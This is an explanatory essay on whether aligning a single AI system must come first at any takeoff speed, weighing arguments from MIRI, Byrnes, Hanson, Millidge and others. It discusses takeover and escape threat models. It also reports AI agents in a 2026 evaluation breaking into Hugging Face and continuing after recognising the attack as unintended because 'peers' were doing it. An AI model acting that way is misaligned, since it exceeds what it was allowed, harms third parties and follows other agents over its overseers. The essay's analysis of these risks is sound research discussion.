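# Must one AI system be aligned first, whether takeoff is fast or slow?

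## What the argument says and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. In much of this work, researchers study one powerful model at a time and ask whether it will pursue the goal its developer intended or some other goal it picked up in training. Yet companies and governments now run many AI systems side by side, on behalf of people whose interests conflict. Critics have asked whether the field has been working on the wrong problem or defining the problem too narrowly.

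Defenders of the older focus have a reply that does not depend on forecasts of how fast AI will improve or how many powerful systems there will be. They argue that many systems nobody knows how to align are no safer than one, so people must learn to align a single system before anything else can work. The reply is persuasive, but "before anything else" can mean several things, and accepting one of them does not require accepting the others.

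### Alignment, principals and the alignment tax

Single-system alignment means making one AI system reliably try to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for. Some writers call this "single/single", "one-to-one" or "intent" alignment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment similarly, and notes that other writers also require an aligned system to do what is good.

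Only the thin sense of alignment matters for this argument. Suppose a bank wants happier customers and asks an AI system to reduce complaints. A system that fixes the causes of the complaints is aligned with the bank, but one that hides the complaints form is not. A system that loyally helps a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster. Alignment in this sense also doesn't guarantee skill, since a system can try to do the right thing and fail.

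For the debate to make sense, the definition of "aligned" must leave open the possibility that aligned systems cause harm. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that people use "misalignment" both for a departure from some target and, more loosely, for any behaviour that turns out badly. On the loose use, a group of aligned systems could never cause a disaster, because the disaster would prove that they were misaligned. Großmann proposes fixing the target beforehand, much as negligence law judges an act by what a person could have known at the time.

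Some cases count as misalignment even in the strict sense. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which found that agents had recognised the attack as unintended and carried on. One wrote that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue".

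The alignment tax is the extra expense, delay or lost performance that may come from building a system safely instead of unsafely. If a developer could train an unsafe model for $100 million and a safe one with the same abilities for $110 million, the tax would be 10 per cent. A low tax helps in any scenario, for slightly different reasons. If a careful developer is racing a careless one, the careful one has to win despite the tax. If many developers go on selling systems alongside each other, all of them have to agree to accept the tax, and a company will more readily accept one per cent more training time than three extra years of tests.

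### Speed and polarity

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last weeks or months, while a slow one might last years or decades. Polarity refers to the number of powers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) calls a scenario unipolar if it contains one AI-enabled superpower and multipolar if it contains several.

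People often conflate fast takeoff with local takeoff, in which one project or system pulls far ahead of all others, because speed affects how much a lead matters. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If the climb from human level to far beyond it takes six weeks, the leader finishes before its rival begins, and the takeoff is local. If the climb takes ten years, a six-month lead covers only a twentieth of it, and the rivals stay within reach of each other.

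This is only a tendency. A laboratory could discover a method that works very quickly and publish it, so that dozens of groups advance rapidly together. A company could also turn a small lead into a large one over twenty years by spending its profits on chips that earn more profits. Critch puts speed and polarity in a two-by-two table and fills in only the multipolar column, because the post is about disasters that have no single culprit. In the table below, the multipolar examples are Critch's, and the unipolar ones are added for illustration.

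| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | One company's lead compounds over two decades until no rival or government can check it. | "Production Web": competing companies automate their management and engineering until people can no longer steer the economy. |
| **Fast takeoff** | One laboratory's system improves itself within weeks to a level far beyond every other system. | "Flash war": two countries rely on automated attack detection to deter each other, and one malfunction sets off a catastrophic war. |

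Critch asks readers not to dwell on speed, arguing that competitive pressure and mutual threats can ruin people whether takeoff is fast or slow. Defenders of single-system alignment also say that speed does not settle the matter, but they draw the opposite conclusion about what to work on. So even knowing the exact speed of takeoff would not show which side is right.

### The argument in four steps

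The prerequisite argument, as it is convenient to call it, runs as follows.

1. Several powerful unaligned systems endanger people as much as one does.
2. Any safe arrangement of many powerful systems needs some systems that are aligned.
3. So people need the ability to align one system, whether takeoff is fast or slow.
4. So research should start there.

In the unipolar case, where one system dominates the world, people clearly need to have aligned that system. The argument needs its opening claim for the multipolar case, where someone might hope that unaligned systems would hold each other in check, as rival states or firms sometimes do. If that hope is sound, the argument loses its main support; otherwise, it follows almost immediately that some systems need to be aligned.

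The conclusion does not quite follow, because people have other ways of staying safe. They could decline to build very powerful systems, or try to confine systems they do not trust. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) treats "controlling untrusted AIs" as a separate research area, which aims to make a model less dangerous even if it is misaligned. The argument therefore applies to a world where people build very powerful systems and cannot rely on confinement alone. The word "some" is also imprecise. The argument does not distinguish between a world where one aligned system in ten is enough and a world where every system must be aligned, although the first would be far easier to reach.

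Neither premise mentions takeoff speed, so if the conclusion about ability holds at all, it holds at every speed. The gap in the reasoning is in the next step, from needing an ability to starting research with it.

### Necessary, first in time, most valuable next

The claim that research should start with single systems may mean that single-system alignment is necessary, so that no arrangement of powerful AI systems can be safe without it. It may also mean that single-system alignment must come first in time, and that work on how systems interact should wait. Or it may be a claim about the margin, that the next researcher to enter the field will do the most good by working on single-system alignment, given the work others are already doing.

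An analogy with cars shows how these claims differ. No road is safe if drivers cannot stop, so sound brakes are necessary. It does not follow that a town should put off its traffic rules until engineers have perfected the brakes. Some rules must wait, since nobody can set a sensible speed limit without knowing stopping distances. But while the brakes are still poor, the town can decide which side of the road people drive on, train its police and debate how junctions should work. If that debate will take ten years, it should start early. Nor does it follow that the next engineer the town hires should work on brakes. If two hundred people already work on brakes and two on junctions, the new engineer may well save more lives by working on junctions.

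The comparison is limited in a way that favours the defenders, because engineers already know how to make brakes. If nobody could yet build a car that stopped, most traffic rules would be useless, and the necessary task would look much more like the urgent one. How much the three claims differ for AI therefore depends on how well people can already align a single system, and on how much of the work on many systems has to wait until that problem is solved.

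Necessity is the least disputed of the three. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes technical solutions for general-purpose AI, a wider category than single-system alignment, as "necessary" but "not sufficient" for overall safety. Critch wants more technical attention on processes that involve many agents, but still writes that giving each agent the right preferences and easing the competition between agents are both "arguably necessary". Hammond and colleagues argue that alignment is not enough, and that researchers should put more effort into cooperation between systems. They are denying that alignment is sufficient, so a defender can agree with them and still hold that it is necessary.

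The order in which to solve these problems is more contentious. Hammond and colleagues call the safety of a single advanced system the simpler problem and describe settings with many agents as strictly more complex. This could be a reason to start with the simple case, but they use it to partly explain a gap in work on many-agent settings, which they say now needs filling.

### How far research has concentrated on single systems

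Whether one more researcher should work on single systems depends partly on how many already do. Hammond and colleagues judge that the "vast majority" of AI safety research has dealt with a single AI system, often with a single human. They support this with examples rather than a count, and their report, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, was meant to draw attention to risks among many systems. They still explain the focus on single systems fairly sympathetically, saying that groups of advanced AI agents were rare when they wrote and that single systems already presented plenty of unsolved problems. They also note that a growing number of proposals for making AI safer involve several systems, for instance by having one model oversee another.

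The habit appears in older research agendas. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, reviewed earlier agendas and found that two did not directly address systems with several stakeholders. One of these was a 2018 agenda in which Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that act on "the user's intentions", with "user" in the singular.

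Delaney and colleagues gathered 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each paper in one category. Better use of human feedback had 31 papers, mechanistic interpretability (reading a model's reasoning from its inner workings) had 19, and multi-agent safety had none. The zero slightly understates the companies' work on multi-agent safety. The count put a paper on several topics only in the category that fitted best, and it left out unpublished work and research on interactions between agents that was not specifically about safety, which DeepMind in particular had published.

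A much larger survey found a less stark pattern. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, 1,775 from two AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. One of its two authors used the titles and abstracts to give each paper up to three labels for the risks it addressed. Among the safety labels, goal conflicts between agents and miscoordination each occur 66 times, social dilemmas and coercive behaviour 42 times, and collusion 6 times. Together these make up 180 of roughly 3,500 safety labels, or about one in twenty. Because a paper can carry more than one label, they come from at most 180 papers, about a tenth of the safety collection. By comparison, misspecified goals and rewards account for 145 labels, and lack of interpretability for 132.

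According to these figures, only a small share of the work dealt with many agents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not count single-system alignment separately, so its share is unknown. The remaining labels cover noisy data, cyberattacks, robots in the physical world and much else. No one checked this set of labels against an independent judgement.

In the same survey, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on the theme that the safety of individual systems does not establish their collective safety. These came from a subset of 163 papers that seriously engage with, or combine, the concerns of both AI safety and AI ethics. This small share describes only work where the two fields overlap, so it would be wrong to report it as six out of 3,555.

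Most AI safety research, though not all, concentrates on single systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, still describes the field as predominantly concerned with individual systems. It traces this focus to an assumption that general AI will arrive as one monolithic machine, which is a different explanation from the prerequisite argument. The pattern has begun to shift, however. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had a heading for trustworthy interaction between agents. Under that heading, it acknowledges that developers do not currently train agents built on language models to handle strategic interactions with competing or hostile agents.

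## The case for aligning one system first at any takeoff speed

Some people who make the prerequisite argument expect one AI to pull far ahead of all the others, so they would have reason to study single systems even without the argument. Others make the argument while granting that AI may improve slowly and that many developers may keep pace with each other. Both groups hold that people must learn to align a single system, but they give different reasons and draw different conclusions about what researchers should do next.

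### One AI in the story, any number in the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the alignment of very powerful AI for about two decades. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people at everything) would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which has no equal. In the online supplement, they explain why the story has only one such AI.

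Yudkowsky and Soares focus on a single leading system partly because they think it is realistic that one will be ahead. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and ChatGPT were each more or less alone in their class when released. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a small change in a system can greatly change its effects. If each neutron in a nuclear reaction produces 0.98 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.02, the reaction explodes. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a hundred generations leave about 130 in the first case and 7,200 in the second. Chimpanzee and human brains are also much alike, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a similar threshold separates today's AI from AI that can develop its own technologies, and that one system will cross it first.

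Their other reason is convenience. A story with many rival AIs would need a lot of distracting detail about factions.

The examples only modestly support the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that other companies later caught up with ChatGPT, so crossing a threshold first does not guarantee a lasting lead. But they write that their argument "doesn't require" such a gap, and they allow that competing companies might improve their AIs in lockstep. In their view, it makes little difference whether one AI or a collection of AIs carries out a plan to gain power at humanity's expense.

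The authors assert this opening premise of the prerequisite argument without defending it here. A group of AIs that already shares a plan against people is obviously dangerous, but a sceptic would doubt that rival AIs would come to share one. The authors refer readers to a separate discussion of that question. They also make an exception if one of the AIs "already cares about us". If that exception holds, the number of AIs may matter, because ten independent developers have ten chances to build one that cares.

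Clara Collier's review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible* (2025), said that its conclusions depend on "a very specific set of beliefs", including a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. She also thought the case needed a fast takeoff. Max Harms, a novelist and alignment researcher, disputed this in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that Sable cannot improve itself much until people have already lost control, and that Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act. Their main premises are that superhuman AI is possible, that developers cannot reliably choose its goals, and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Harms argued that none of these depends on speed.

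Collier's more difficult objection is that if AI improves gradually, people will get more than one try at aligning it and can learn from their mistakes. Harms compared this to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers may have launched many spacecraft before, and what they learned will help, but they still have only one chance to deflect this asteroid. Similarly, a weak AI that tries to take over and fails may teach people something, but it gives them no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) adds that many of the faults that matter in a superintelligence do not naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. For instance, an AI gains nothing by trying to escape if it cannot succeed.

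Collier replied that she had made the book's view of takeoff sound too extreme. She still held that the book's scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and the systems before it.

Both sides have a point, because even a slow takeoff can contain a discontinuity. A takeoff that lasts twenty years still includes a first day on which some AI could overpower everyone, even if its abilities rose smoothly until then. A slow takeoff makes people much safer if most of the alignment work done before that day still holds afterwards, but the extra years help less if little of it does. So the case for alignment made by Yudkowsky, Soares and Harms doesn't require a fast takeoff, but its pessimism depends on how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Harms called it a hard call whether the first dangerous AI will closely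 resemble current models.

### What an agreement between developers would buy

In a 2022 essay, Soares wrote that a solution to the "sharp left turn" is "necessary but not sufficient". He uses the term for the point at which an AI's abilities begin to work far beyond anything in its training while its alignment fails to keep up. He considered about a dozen approaches to AI safety and asked whether each addressed this problem. His essay answers the suggestion that, if competition is the danger, developers could agree to stop racing and would then perhaps need less alignment research.

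Soares doubted that the leading developers would agree to an alliance, but he supported attempts to form one. He thought it would relieve much of the time pressure but leave the technical problem unchanged. People outside the alliance could still build a dangerous AI, and the cost would fall each year. If it halved every year, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years, and far more groups could afford it. The alliance would therefore have to use its time to end the danger permanently, under leaders able to tell a sound plan from a bad one.

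Soares gave much the same answer about governments. He expected that officials would not be able to tell real solutions from false ones, and he did not think worldwide coordination was achievable, although he encouraged people to prove him wrong. But he accepted that good enough global coordination would be "a win condition". This concession is important because it means alignment is necessary only if politics fails. Soares was confident that politics would fail, but he supported this mainly with his own impressions of how AI developers get along and of how poorly the world has prepared for pandemics. He said at the start that he was summarising his views, not arguing for them in full.

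Soares wrote this part of the essay as a dialogue with an imaginary Andrew Critch, and warned readers that his imaginary opponents were not the real people. The warning matters here because the imaginary Critch wants developers and governments to reach an agreement, while the real Critch wanted technical research on interactions among many agents, alongside work on alignment. Soares's reply works against replacing technical work with politics, but it barely addresses the research Critch was promoting.

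Soares also thought that alignment was only normally hard, and that the trouble was how few people were working on its central difficulty. For one kind of theoretical work, he imagined what fifty people might achieve instead of the three to six then doing it. He did not think single-system research in general was neglected, but he believed that most people in the field were working on something else under the name of alignment. The number of published papers would not reassure him, since a paper on better human feedback counts as single-system research but may do nothing about the sharp left turn. So Soares and his critics could both be right when he called his own topic neglected and they said the same of work on many agents.

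### Why a slow takeoff may still be too short

JP Addison made the opposite case on the Effective Altruism Forum in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021). He had long expected a fast takeoff and a single dominant AI, but was now half persuaded that takeoff would be slow and that there would be several competing powers. He therefore suspected that a rigorous solution to alignment had become less necessary and that competition had become the greater worry.

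Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who acknowledged his stake in the answer, replied that alignment research "right now" was a top priority in either world. He added that it was certainly not the only thing to do, and that some work made sense specifically for a world with many powers.

Byrnes opened with the choice of which kind of AI to build. He counted about a dozen research programmes that might lead to human-level AI, some of which may be much easier to make safe than others. Ideally, people would speed up the safest and hold back the rest, but alignment researchers would first have to find out which programmes are promising, and convince other experts, long before any of them came close to succeeding. Once someone has published the code for a very powerful system, nobody can stop others from using and improving it. Byrnes thought people would also have to start working on a ban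 while such AI was still far off, if they could ban it at all.

Byrnes then asked how long a takeoff would have to be for people to put off the problem safely. Programmers can watch software do the wrong thing and still be unable to fix it, and alignment could turn out like that. Once somebody finds a good method, other developers still have to accept it. He thought this might take years or even decades, given how slowly scientists change their minds and standards committees, regulators and treaty negotiators work.

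The argument amounts to a simple sum. Let *S* be the number of years needed to solve alignment, *A* the number needed for all the important developers to adopt the solution, and *T* the length of the takeoff. If research begins when the takeoff does, people will be ready by the end of it only if

*S* + *A* ≤ *T*.

If research begins *L* years before a takeoff that lasts *T* years, there are *L* + *T* years to find and adopt a solution. If finding a solution takes fifteen years, adopting it takes ten and the takeoff lasts ten, research has to begin fifteen years before the takeoff starts. This calculation is optimistic, since an AI could become dangerous well before the takeoff ends.

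Nobody knows any of these numbers, as Byrnes himself said. He accepted that a takeoff of a hundred years would be slow enough. He thought ten years might be enough if somebody immediately found a solution that was simple, free, easy to understand and able to work for much stronger systems, but he considered it much more likely that people would need to prepare in advance.

This is a good reason to study alignment before powerful AI arrives, but not to make other safety research wait for alignment. An inspection scheme for AI developers also takes years to design and years to adopt, so by the same reasoning, people should start on that early too. Byrnes's point about adoption even strengthens the case for work on institutions. If agreement could take decades, people who want a safe method to spread quickly should start building the committees and treaties before they have the method.

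Byrnes also accepted Addison's reply that a slow takeoff makes the technical problem easier, because people may get more than one attempt, and makes many of the problems of competition harder, though he would have said "less hard" instead of "easier". Addison's point limits the whole argument, because it means speed can change how a researcher should divide the next year between the two problems, even if it never removes the need for alignment.

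Four years later, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argued from a different picture of the future. He held a view, which he called unusual, that getting from some new kind of AI to a far more powerful one will take very little research. If so, he expected the takeoff to be "extremely sharp and local", with no deployment of the dangerous kind of AI before it took over. People would then have no chance to observe the fault in a working product, so they would have to do nearly all of their preparation in advance.

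### How a crowded field raises the bar

Byrnes also argued that a low alignment tax helps at either speed. In a slow takeoff with many developers, he thought they might all agree to 1 per cent more training time. He was much less hopeful if safety required 100 times as much computing power and three more years of tests before release. He noted that companies already have some reasons to accept such a tax, because they want to keep control of their systems, avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations, and their employees care about their children's future.

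A commenter named Mauricio had already suggested another reason: a slow takeoff would leave time for small and medium-sized accidents, which would frighten customers and regulators and push companies to take more care. Addison was less sure. He replied that a few leading laboratories not yet run ruthlessly for profit could probably be persuaded to give up 10 per cent for safety, but that a trillion-dollar company would do so only under heavy public pressure. Neither had data on how large companies respond.

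The tax also changes what counts as a solution. A developer with a long lead can use an expensive method, because no rival will overtake it in the meantime. In a crowded field, an aligned system has to compete with unaligned systems that other people are already using. Defenders of single-system alignment conclude that researchers in a multipolar world still have to make a system do what its principal wants, but must also make it nearly as cheap and capable as an unsafe one.

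How far the bar rises depends on whether the tax applies once or compounds every year. Suppose two companies run by AI, one aligned and one not, start out equal. If safety costs the aligned company a tenth of its capital at the outset and nothing afterwards, it keeps about 47 per cent of their combined wealth as long as both grow at the same rate. If safety instead cuts its yearly growth from 10 per cent to 9, while the other company still grows at 10, its share falls to 39 per cent after fifty years. If its growth is cut to 5 per cent, its share falls to 9 per cent over the same period. This suggests that in a world with many competing AI systems, a safety method that sets a system back a lot once may be much better than one that slows it down a little every year.

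Byrnes applied a similar test to agent foundations, theoretical research on the nature of goals and rational action. He supposed for the sake of argument that it could produce only a safe method with a high tax. In a slow takeoff with many developers, that method would be almost certainly useless. In a fast one it would be "probably useless", since a careful developer might just be far enough ahead to use it anyway. Byrnes doubted that researchers in the area expected their work to yield only high-tax methods. But the example shows that a multipolar world can change which alignment research is worth doing, even if alignment remains necessary.

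The higher bar may also be impossible to meet. Perhaps no aligned system can match an unaligned one that is free to do anything. Aligned systems would then need either a head start or rules that made unsafe systems equally expensive. If the rules add 10 per cent to every developer's costs, none of them loses ground to the others. Better alignment methods and better agreements can therefore partly substitute for each other, so someone who accepts the higher bar has a reason to work on both.

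Alignment might be easier in one respect if no single AI can quickly take control. Addison hoped that people could then build many systems, watch how they behave and discard the bad ones, so that no design would have to be perfect at the first attempt. This works only if bad systems show their faults while people can still discard them, which depends on the question that divided Harms and Collier.

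### Where the next researcher should go

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, commented on Critch's 2021 post about multipolar failure. He judged that the post's disaster story needed failures of both alignment and coordination. If either failure were removed or made much milder, he thought, the story would not be very plausible. His best guess was that, other things being equal, one more technical researcher would do more good working on alignment than on coordination.

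Shah's claim was about the next researcher's effort, and his account of the story weakens the case that alignment is necessary. If better coordination alone could prevent this disaster, then preventing it doesn't require solving alignment, though preventing other disasters might.

His account also helps explain why reasonable people disagree about priorities. Suppose alignment fails with probability *a*, coordination fails with probability *c*, and the two failures are independent. The probability of the disaster is then *a* × *c*, which is 32 per cent if *a* is 40 per cent and *c* is 80 per cent. Cutting *a* by five percentage points lowers it to 28 per cent, while cutting *c* by the same amount lowers it only to 30 per cent. Alignment is the better target here because coordination will probably fail anyway. If the two figures were swapped, coordination would be the better target. This calculation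 leaves out how hard each cut is to make. Shah's short opinion did not compare the difficulty either, but referred readers to a longer discussion.

In 2022, Soares thought that coordination was close to hopeless and that alignment was merely neglected, so he wanted more people to work on the technical problem. By 2025, MIRI described the odds of aligning a superintelligence built within the next decade as "extraordinarily low" but said that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent without such a response. They still believed that nobody could safely build a superintelligence without solving alignment, but they no longer expected anyone to solve it in time, so they urged governments to stop developers from building one.

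Critch objected that almost everyone worried about human extinction went into alignment and almost nobody into cooperation between systems. He wanted newcomers to have more than one way to contribute, but he had never asked alignment researchers to give up their work. He and Shah agreed that, for any particular person, the choice between the two fields probably matters less than which one interests them more.

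## The case that beliefs about takeoff and utility maximizers justified the focus

According to the prerequisite argument, people need alignment whether takeoff is fast or slow. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that whether anyone should be working on it yet depends on takeoff speed. He has argued since before 2010 that society has little reason to put great effort into controlling future AI unless one system might suddenly overtake the rest of the world. If he is right, researchers who no longer expect this have lost most of their reason for starting early.

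### Hanson's case for waiting

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson spelled out the beliefs needed to expect a fast local takeoff, or "foom". A small team finds a big improvement in the design of its AI. The improved AI helps the team find several more, while everybody else's systems improve much less. Within hours to months, the team's AI is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at improving itself. Expecting this takes more than believing that machines will become much smarter than people, or that they will do so soon, because it requires a team that starts out tiny to overtake everyone else combined, including all the other AI teams.

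Hanson accepted that if this can happen, safety may depend on how the team designs its first system. Otherwise, he thought people could rely on whatever already keeps large organisations in check. Firms and governments are more powerful than any individual and, in his view, smarter. People control them by suing them, taking their business elsewhere, shunning them or voting for policies that hurt them, not by inspecting their motives or approving each action. An AI's owner also has a strong incentive to keep control of it, since the owner suffers directly when it goes wrong.

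In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson applied this to particular jobs. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole company or army could do more harm before its owners cut off its supplies, but investors and governments already guard against coups by human managers and generals. For AI drivers that might hit bystanders, he recommended liability insurance. He also thought that engineers usually have to see how a system works before they can control it, and that money invested now would pay for far more research later. He was puzzled by colleagues who rejected the foom scenario but still wanted to start immediately. If AI progress is no more sudden than progress in other technologies, he asked, "why are early efforts at AI control design especially valuable?"

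Hanson can agree that aligning a single system is necessary, at least in the sense that the taxi firm needs a scheduler that does what the firm wants. But he rejects the idea that everyone else should pay for research on the problem long before the systems exist.

Hanson's confidence in the usual safeguards depends on failures staying small. An insurer can pay for a crashed car, but nobody could compensate a country that had permanently lost control of its army. Hanson replied in effect that he saw no reason to fear an AI coup more than a human one. That is reasonable if the AI is about as capable as the people and other AIs who would resist it, but whether it would be is the point in dispute.

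### Jumps, averages and an expired forecast

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few big jumps. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts, he explained why this matters for the timing of research. Suppose people expect human-level AI in two hundred years on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come in any year, the chance that it arrives is half a per cent next year and about 5 per cent within ten years, so people had better prepare now. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, it might arrive within 10 per cent of the expected date, between 180 and 220 years away, and people could safely ignore it for a long time.

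He thought most innovation was gradual. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the most cited papers in any academic field account for only a small fraction of its citations. He conceded that AlphaGo looked like a jump, but no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He believed human-level AI was at least a century away.

That forecast has held up poorly. Hanson also advised researchers to wait only until they could see AI systems doing concrete tasks in which losing control matters. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were doing such a task. So someone who accepted his whole argument in 2017 has much less reason to wait now, even if AI has improved smoothly all along.

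### One ruling AI or many

The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in January 2026 that most discussion of AI had, until recently, assumed that a single AI would end up in control. He based this on his impression of the literature, not a count. Some writers assumed it because they expected foom, and others took it for granted. He called this view "AI monotheism" and the alternative, in which many AIs hold roughly equal power for a long time, "AI polytheism". One of his examples of monotheism, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, fits only loosely, because by his own description it may end with an American and a Chinese AI splitting the world between them.

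Millidge describes what follows from assuming that one AI will rule. Its values would determine everything else, including whether anybody still owns anything, and developers would have only one attempt at aligning it. A careful developer who came second would have no effect on the outcome, so every developer would be tempted to give up as much safety as necessary to win. Under those conditions, it makes sense to treat the alignment of one system as the overriding problem.

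If there are many AIs, a badly aligned one need not be fatal. As long as attack is not much easier than defence, the aligned majority can contain it, as societies contain criminals. Developers can also use what they learn from one system to improve the next. Millidge thought that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 if they had never seen it or its predecessors, whereas a few years of trial and error produced methods that work reasonably well. And a company that falls a few months behind loses some market share rather than all influence over the future.

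But he did not think that having many AIs would necessarily be safer, and noted that people have generally considered this the worse case for alignment. AIs that spend some of their effort on helping people may lose out to AIs that spend all of it on expanding. Even if all the AIs start out aligned, they may drift as they learn from one another. His hopeful version does not depend on a single attempt, but it still needs a high enough proportion of aligned AIs to contain the others, so it supports the claim that people must know how to align a system.

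The outcome depends largely on how quickly the leading AI can double its own abilities. If they double every week, an AI with a three-month lead will be about 8,000 times as capable as its rival by the time the rival reaches the level where the leader started. If doubling takes six months, it will be only 1.4 times as capable. Millidge noted that training a new model currently takes about three to six months, which leaves little room for repeated self-improvement in a close race.

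It also matters whether self-improvement gets easier or harder as it goes on. One simple way to write this is

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^*p*,

where *C* is the AI's capability, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. If *p* is 1, capability grows exponentially, and two AIs that start three months apart keep the same ratio between them for ever. If *p* is greater than 1, the leader pulls further and further away. If *p* is less than 1, the leader stays ahead but the ratio shrinks towards one. Millidge thought that the indirect evidence pointed to diminishing returns, which correspond to a *p* below 1, and he leaned weakly against a runaway. He was careful to add that an AI able to learn new skills without retraining might improve much faster.

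### What utility maximizers added

Early arguments often combined a sudden takeoff with a picture of AI as a utility maximizer. Such a system gives every possible outcome *o* a number *U*(*o*), and chooses the action *a* for which the expected value

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

is highest. Nothing counts except what is in *U*. If its designers forget to include clean air, the system will give up any amount of clean air for a tiny gain in something they did include. Add a sudden takeoff, and the future depends on one function inside one machine. It is easy to see why anybody who believed both things would study that machine and leave interactions among many AIs for later.

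Yudkowsky and Soares used to argue in roughly these terms. One reviewer of their 2025 book thought they had tried to broaden their outlook but kept sounding as though they still held the old one. The reviewer expected AIs in the most dangerous period to have several conflicting goals rather than a single consistent scale for ranking outcomes. Such an AI would have to resolve these conflicts as it became more capable, and some resolutions might leave people a share of the future. The reviewer accepted that AIs may come to resemble utility maximizers as they approach perfect rationality, but thought this would happen too late to matter much.

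Without utility maximizers, it is harder to argue that any small error in an AI's goals will be fatal. The need for alignment survives, though. A bank's AI that hides the complaints form is misaligned whether it has a utility function or a jumble of half-learned habits. A jumble of habits may even be a reason to study AIs in groups, since the presence of other AIs could affect which habit comes out. (Whether rival AIs would have to be utility maximizers to join forces against people is a separate matter.)

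### Why people did it, what they said and whether they were right

Hanson called foom the "main reason" for society to worry about AI. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, objected in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019) that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, doubted that foom was likely and still thought alignment urgent. Hanson answered that he had meant the best arguments for worrying and was "not trying to categorize people's motivations." Dai replied that this had not been clear, because Hanson's post included a Twitter poll that asked people for their motives.

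The two of them had run into an ambiguity between the cause of the focus on single systems, the stated reasons for it and its justification. The cause is whatever led people to work on single systems, which might include a frightening book, the available jobs or, as Hammond and colleagues suggest, the fact that groups of advanced AI agents hardly existed. The stated reasons are the ones people wrote down. The justification is whatever makes the focus a good idea, if anything does. A researcher might have joined the field because of foom, now defend the work by pointing to a slow takeoff, and be right to focus on single systems for some other reason.

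There is good evidence that a sudden takeoff was among the stated reasons for the focus. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski examined *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that set out the early case in most detail. He found that Bostrom's argument relied on a sudden jump in ability to show that one AI could gain a decisive advantage, that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that an AI was likely to behave well until it was strong enough to turn on them.

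There is much less evidence about causes. Adamczewski could not always tell which arguments motivated people, and asked them to say. Polls do not help much either. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson interpreted a popular survey answer as fear of foom, and a reader objected that the answer also covered many slow takeoffs.

People could also act on foom without thinking it likely. A reader of Adamczewski's essay had the impression that many people who worried about a sudden jump gave it less than even odds. A commenter on Dai's post explained why that could be sensible. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and a slow one would give enough warning to attract ten times as much funding. Today's money should then go towards preparing for a fast one, because nobody will be able to spend money on that later. On this reasoning, foom could still deserve most of the early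 effort even if it became a good deal less likely.

### The case without foom

Dai's post gives four reasons for urgency that do not require a local takeoff. AIs far more capable than people may stop respecting human property rights. Alignment may take so many resources that aligned AIs could never catch up if unaligned ones came first. Even if property rights hold, AIs may take over most of the economy at a pace that is slow for them but quick for people. Very capable AIs may also be able to change what people believe and want, through propaganda, cults or clever philosophy, so that a person would need an equally capable aligned AI for protection.

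These possibilities answer Hanson directly, since lawsuits, competition and votes all depend on people keeping their property, their bargaining power and their own minds. But each is stated in only a few lines. Adamczewski noticed a similar lack of detail more generally. Christiano and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, had dropped the sudden jump and kept alignment as the main problem, but the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's and left it unclear why people could not fix misaligned AIs while the AIs were still weak. One alignment researcher replied that a fault can be obvious and still hard to fix, and that people may go on using a system that is aligned enough to be useful. The researcher still expected people to cope, mostly out of a general faith in humanity.

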